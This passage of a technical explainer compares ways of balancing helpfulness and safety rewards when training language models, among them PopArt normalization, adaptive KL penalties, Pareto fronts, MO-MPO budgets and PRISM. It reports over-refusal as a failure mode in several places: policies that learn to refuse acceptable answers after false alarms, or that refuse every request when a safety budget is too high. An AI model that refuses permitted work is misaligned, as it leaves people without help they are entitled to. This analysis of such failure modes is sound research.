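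PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games. Its median score was 0.4 percentage points higher and its mean was 34 points higher, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester. Scores on some individual games changed much more than the median, in both directions. With PopArt, the program learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored much higher on Centipede, but it scored lower on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the valuable mothership and advance quickly, while the clipped version shot at anything that moved and ended up with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the program considering only rewards within about a dozen seconds.

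Dividing each of several rewards by its own running standard deviation changes the best strategy because it sets the balance between them, whereas dividing a game's only reward by a positive number has no such effect. Later work still keeps these statistics separate. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives each of a network's prediction outputs its own PopArt estimates and keeps the standard deviation between 0.001 and 1,000. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) allows a range from 0.0001 to 1,000,000. The lower limit matters most when a reward is nearly saturated, because it caps how much the division can enlarge small differences.

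*Return-based Scaling* suggests that Adam, a widely used optimization algorithm, already cancels many differences in scale. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so doubling every reward has little lasting effect. But if helpfulness and safety are summed into one reward, Adam receives only their combined gradient and can't restore the balance between them.

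### A falling safety spread

This example uses invented numbers to compare how different kinds of normalization respond to the same change. The safety reward is 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. At first, half the responses are unsafe, so the spread of the safety reward is 1.0. Later, only 1% are unsafe, and the spread falls to 0.2. Helpfulness has a spread of 1.0 throughout, and λ = 1. The table gives the effective weight of safety relative to helpfulness, both for this safety model and for one whose scores are all twice as large.

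| Normalization of each reward | At first | Later | At first, safety scores doubled | Later, safety scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Statistics frozen at the start | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Continuous standardization | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Continuous, but never dividing by less than 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Frozen statistics correct for the safety model's units but not for changes during training. Continuous standardization corrects for both. A lower limit of 0.5 is a compromise, but its effect again depends on the model's units.

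A falling effective weight isn't necessarily a fault. Without normalization, or with frozen statistics, an unsafe response always scores 2 points less than a safe one, so the objective stays the same. Safety has less influence on the update only because fewer responses are unsafe. With continuous standardization, the gap grows from 2 points to 10, so the objective changes as the policy improves. The larger gap helps eliminate the last violations if the safety labels are right. If most of the 1% of responses still flagged are false alarms, the policy loses 10 points for acceptable answers and may learn to refuse instead.

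Running statistics take time to adjust when rewards change. The next table applies PopArt's formulas for the mean and standard deviation to the original safety reward, with η = 0.01 and batch averages in place of single targets. The middle column shows what happens after the share of unsafe responses drops abruptly from 50% to 1%. The last column shows what happens after it rises from 1% to 50%, as it might if a developer added a new kind of attack to the training prompts.

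| Updates since the change | Effective weight after the drop | Effective weight after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

The intended weight is 1.0 throughout. After the drop, safety has too little weight for hundreds of updates because the old, widely spread scores still dominate the running estimate. The average safety score has also moved from 0 to 0.98, and the estimate counts that movement as spread. A run this short could therefore have the wrong balance for most of its length after a drop. After the rise, the weight is up to five times too large, but the error mostly disappears within 100 updates. Group normalization has no such delay, but it estimates each spread from only a few responses.

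### Changing the weights deliberately

Developers can also adjust weights during training in response to what they measure. Ziegler and colleagues did this with the KL penalty, because runs that used the same β but different random seeds ended up at quite different distances from the starting model. They chose a target for the KL divergence and, in some experiments, updated β by

β_new = β(1 + 0.1e),

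where e is the relative deviation from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is twice the target, β rises by 2% per update and takes 35 updates to double. The rule can compensate for a reward model whose scores have all grown, but it treats the total reward as one quantity and can't correct the balance between helpfulness and safety.

Rules for that balance can produce opposite corrections. In the example where unsafe responses become rare, continuous standardization makes the penalty for each one five times as large. A Lagrange multiplier with a limit of 5% unsafe responses would lower the penalty instead, because the policy is already within the limit. The two 2026 corrections to GDPO described earlier also move the weight of a nearly satisfied goal in opposite directions.

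The right direction can't be determined from the spread alone. The spread may be small because the policy answers safely, because it refuses everything, or because the safety model can't distinguish between the policy's new responses. A rule that always restores the original spread would strengthen the safety signal in all three cases. Testing the policy on harmless prompts would reveal needless refusals, and new human labels on its latest responses would show whether the safety model still works.

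## Improvement budgets and mixed policies in place of reward weights

Most of the methods described so far merge the rewards into one score or advantage for each response and then update the policy. A developer can instead compute a separate improved policy for each reward and combine those policies. DeepMind did this for robots in 2020, and a method from July 2026 does it for language models. This approach is meant to avoid two weaknesses of a weighted sum. The result of a weighted sum depends on the scale of each reward, and some reasonable compromises are out of reach whatever the weights.

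### The Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it. The set of all such policies is the *Pareto front*. Moving along the front means giving up some of one objective to gain some of another.

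Suppose a developer can choose between three policies and gives helpfulness a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers everything | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B: refuses everything | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C: gives careful partial answers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three are on the front, since C is safer than A and more helpful than B, but no weight selects C. Its weighted total is always 4, while the better of A and B always scores at least 5. Rescaling a reward doesn't help, because that only changes its weight. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the front curves inward. If C scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

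A policy that acts like A half the time and like B the other half averages 5 on both objectives, so it dominates C. Qiu and colleagues note that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomize in this way, but not if they can't. Language models do randomize, but half of this mixture's answers would be completely unsafe, which isn't visible in the average. The weights also give little control over the mixture. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them tie, and even a slight change in a weight or a reward's scale makes A or B the only optimum.

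The problem also appears in experiments on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. On a version with an inward-curving front, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that 11 weightings failed to cover the front, while an algorithm that tracks many trade-offs at once missed only one point.

*Tchebycheff scalarization* trains a policy to minimize its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on any objective, instead of maximizing a weighted sum. With equal weights, A and B each fall 10 points short on one objective and C falls 6 short on both, so C wins. Qiu and colleagues prove that this rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but its choice still depends on scale. Doubling the safety scores raises the largest shortfall to 20 for A and 12 for C but leaves it at 10 for B, so B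 wins. The developer also has to know the best achievable scores, which *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as demanding to estimate when training must stay safe. The rule left large gaps in the Deep Sea Treasure test, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version struggled with fronts that both curved inward and were broken into pieces.

### A budget for each objective

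*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MO-MPO, an algorithm in which the developer limits how far each objective may move the policy in one step. For every action, the algorithm estimates Q_k, the total future reward the action should bring on objective k. For a language model that receives one score per response, Q_k would be that score.

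For each objective, MO-MPO computes the improved policy q_k with the highest average Q_k whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most ε_k. This limit is the objective's budget. The solution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty:

q_k ∝ π_old · exp(Q_k/η_k).

The *temperature* η_k does the job of β, but the developer doesn't set it. The algorithm finds the η that minimizes

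η · ε_k + η · (average over situations of ln(average over actions of exp(Q_k/η))).

It then trains one new policy to match all the q_k as closely as possible, with a further limit on the total change. If the policy can represent any set of probabilities, the closest match is the plain average of the q_k.

This explains why the scale of a reward has no effect. If we multiply every Q_k by a positive constant c and write the new temperature as c · η′, the constant cancels inside the exponential, and the whole expression becomes c times the original, with η′ in place of η. The minimum is therefore at η′ = η_k, so the new temperature is c · η_k. Since cQ_k/(cη_k) = Q_k/η_k, the improved policy is unchanged. Adding a constant to every Q_k also leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant shifts the expression equally for every η and then cancels in q_k.

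For example, suppose the current policy complies with a borderline prompt half the time, complying scores 1 point higher on helpfulness than refusing, and the helpfulness budget is 0.01. The fitted temperature is then 3.5, and q_k complies 57.1% of the time. If the helpfulness model's scores were 20 times as large, the temperature would be 70 and q_k would not change. A safety objective that favors refusing, with a budget of 0.002, gives a policy that complies 46.8% of the time. The average of the two policies complies 52% of the time. If the budgets were equal, the average would comply half the time, as the current policy does.

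For small budgets, the temperature is roughly the spread of Q_k divided by √(2ε_k). MO-MPO therefore works much like standardizing each reward separately and giving it a weight of √(2ε_k). But it uses one temperature per objective for all situations, while group normalization computes a new spread for each group of responses. Group normalization can thus make a trivial safety difference on one prompt count as much as a grave one on another, whereas MO-MPO keeps the trivial one small.

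### Tests with rescaled rewards

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with a version of the same algorithm that used a weighted sum. Their simplest test had three actions: one best for the first objective, one best for the second, and a compromise. They trained policies for three priorities.

| Priority | Weights | Budgets | Action learned by both methods | Weighted sum, first reward × 20 | MO-MPO, first reward × 20 |
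|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.01 | Compromise | Best for first | Compromise |
| First objective | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.002 | Best for first | Best for first | Best for first |
| Second objective | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.002, 0.01 | Best for second | Best for first | Best for second |

This confirms the algebra in a case where the values are known exactly. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible with a penalty on forceful movements, and the algorithm had to learn the value of speed during training. When the team multiplied the penalty by 10, the MO-MPO policies still ran well, but the weighted-sum policies no longer did.

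The team scored each set of policies by its *hypervolume*, here the area of outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. Multiplying the penalty by 10 stretches one axis tenfold, so the area should grow tenfold if the policies behave as before. It grew from 5.9 million to 69 million for MO-MPO, but only from 5.0 million to 26 million for the weighted sum. The team tested the same three penalty weights, from 0.01 to 0.1, at both scales. A developer who noticed the change could have divided the weights by 10, so the result shows that budgets save re-tuning but does not show that they reach better policies.

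The evidence that MO-MPO finds better policies than a weighted sum is mixed. In Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten points on the Pareto front and the weighted sum found eight. But the team tried 303 combinations of budgets and only 101 weightings, and expected better-chosen weights to find the other two points. On a five-objective task in which a humanoid imitated recorded human movements, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume (3.86 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.41 × 10⁻⁶), although the team judged MO-MPO's movements to be closer to the recordings.

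### Weights on the improved policies

A follow-up paper, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2021), moved the priorities to the second step. Its method, DiME, improves the policy for each objective separately, then weights each improved policy when fitting the new one. The scale of the rewards still cancels if the algorithm fits each temperature to a KL limit.

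DiME found compromises along an inward-curving front where the weighted sum found only the two extremes. This may not carry over to language models. The test had one continuous action, and the policy was a bell curve judged by its center. The center of a bell curve fitted to two different improved policies falls between them, at a compromise. A language model can represent two separate kinds of answer and switch between them at random instead of compromising.

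If policies A, B and C in the example are each a single response and start out equally likely, then with equal budgets the helpfulness step favors A by the same amount that the safety step favors B. C's probability falls when the two results are averaged, because (exp(10/η) + 1)/2 is greater than exp(4/η) for every temperature η. Repeated updates therefore lead to a mixture of A and B rather than to C. Separate improvement removes the dependence on scale but doesn't guarantee a balanced answer.

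### PRISM

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of separate policies to language models. Among earlier methods, Rewarded Soup averages the parameters of separately trained models, and MOD mixes their next-token predictions (*Which Preferences to Train On?*, 2026). The new method, PRISM, instead trains all its policies together inside one language model. It has a *positive policy* for each reward and one *negative policy* for responses that fail on any reward. Each policy is the same model with a different learned prefix added to the prompt.

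To write a response, PRISM combines the scores z that these policies give to each possible next token:

z = α_1 z_1 + α_2 z_2 + … − γ z_neg, where the α's minus γ add up to 1.

During training, the combined policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. PRISM standardizes each reward within the group, passes it through a sigmoid to get a bounded score, and uses that score to update only that reward's positive policy. The negative policy learns to favor responses with a low geometric mean of these scores. Its updates change only its own prefix, so the shared model doesn't learn from bad responses.

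Despite the paper's title, PRISM's derivation starts from a weighted sum of the rewards, minus γ times a penalty that is large when any reward is low. If every positive policy were the best policy for its own reward, doubling a reward would have the same effect as doubling its α. PRISM is independent of reward scale because it standardizes each reward separately, as GDPO does.

The penalty could favor a balanced policy. If the penalty is minus the lower of the two scores and the α's are equal, A and B in the earlier example each total 5 + 5γ, and C totals 4 + 8γ. C therefore has the highest total when γ exceeds 1/3. Liang and colleagues used a γ of only 0.05 when they tested different weights.

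They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. Each cell gives the usefulness score, then the harmlessness score.

| Test prompts | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03, 3.49 | 2.95, 3.44 | 3.17, 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03, 4.03 | 3.03, 4.02 | 3.14, 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79, 6.34 | 4.79, 6.33 | 4.86, 6.36 |

PRISM scored best on every measure, but only by small margins, and the gain in harmlessness was smallest on PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF group's own data. The comparison has the same weaknesses as the GD²PO tests, including the use of general training prompts and the lack of refusal rates, so it provides little evidence about performance on harmful or borderline requests.

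The gains on science questions were larger but came mainly from formatting. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, PRISM raised the share of correctly formatted answers on the GPQA test to 81%, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%. For a Qwen model of the same size, PRISM's published overall score is 71.3, against 63.3 for GDPO, but one of the averages behind PRISM's score doesn't match the columns it summarizes. Recalculating that average like the others lowers PRISM's overall score to 65.9 and its lead from 8.0 points to 2.6.

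Developers can also change the α's after training. In a tool-calling test with rewards for correctness, format and length, Liang and colleagues raised each α in turn to 0.55 and kept the other two at 0.25. Each reward's measure was highest when its α was the largest. When a user asked for two movie tickets, the version with the highest α for correctness called the purchase tool, while the other two only looked up showtimes. Adjustable α's make it easy to correct a bad balance without retraining, but anyone who controls them can also reduce safety.

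With N rewards, PRISM runs N + 1 copies of each response through the model, so two rewards need about three times the computation of a single policy. The copies run in parallel, and latency barely increased on eight H800 GPUs.

| Setup | Seconds per response | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 2.01 | 127.6 |
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.04 | 125.7 |
| PRISM, three rewards | 2.12 | 121.1 |

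A busy server would have less spare capacity for the extra copies, so running them would probably reduce the number of users it serves.

### Objections to budgets

A budget still sets a priority, and its units are hard to interpret. In the three-action test, the team paired weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with budgets of 0.01 and 0.002. The weights differ by a factor of 9 and the budgets by a factor of 5, but the first objective moves the policy only about 2.2 times as far as the second, because influence grows with the square root of a small budget. The 2020 paper argues that budgets are more intuitive than weights because a developer can set them without knowing the rewards' scale. The same group's 2021 paper calls DiME's weights easier to interpret than budgets, and *Safe and Balanced* (2024) returns to ordinary reward weights as the more straightforward choice.

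Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that if a penalty's budget is too high, a robot can minimize the penalty by not moving at all. The equivalent for a language model would be to refuse every request.

Budgets limit each objective's influence per step, not the final level of safety. Thousands of small steps can add up to a large change in the policy, so a developer can't infer from a safety budget of 0.01 how many responses will be unsafe at the end. Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) address this in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* by adjusting the priorities during training until the policy meets set constraints. As in Safe RLHF, the result then depends on the cost model's scale and offset. According to *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, such methods may also violate their constraints during training.

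A budget also does not protect against a wrong reward model, because the algorithm fits the temperature the same way whether or not the scores are accurate. As with continuous standardization, a safety reward keeps its full influence even when the remaining differences in its scores are noise or false alarms. For example, if a safety model flags 1% of responses, removing all of them requires a KL divergence of only about 0.01, so a budget of 0.01 allows a safety policy that almost never gives flagged responses.

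Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed a related problem early in training, when large budgets let unreliable value estimates push the policy in the wrong direction. Smaller budgets slow this down and give developers more time to notice the error, but the policy keeps moving the wrong way until someone corrects the reward.
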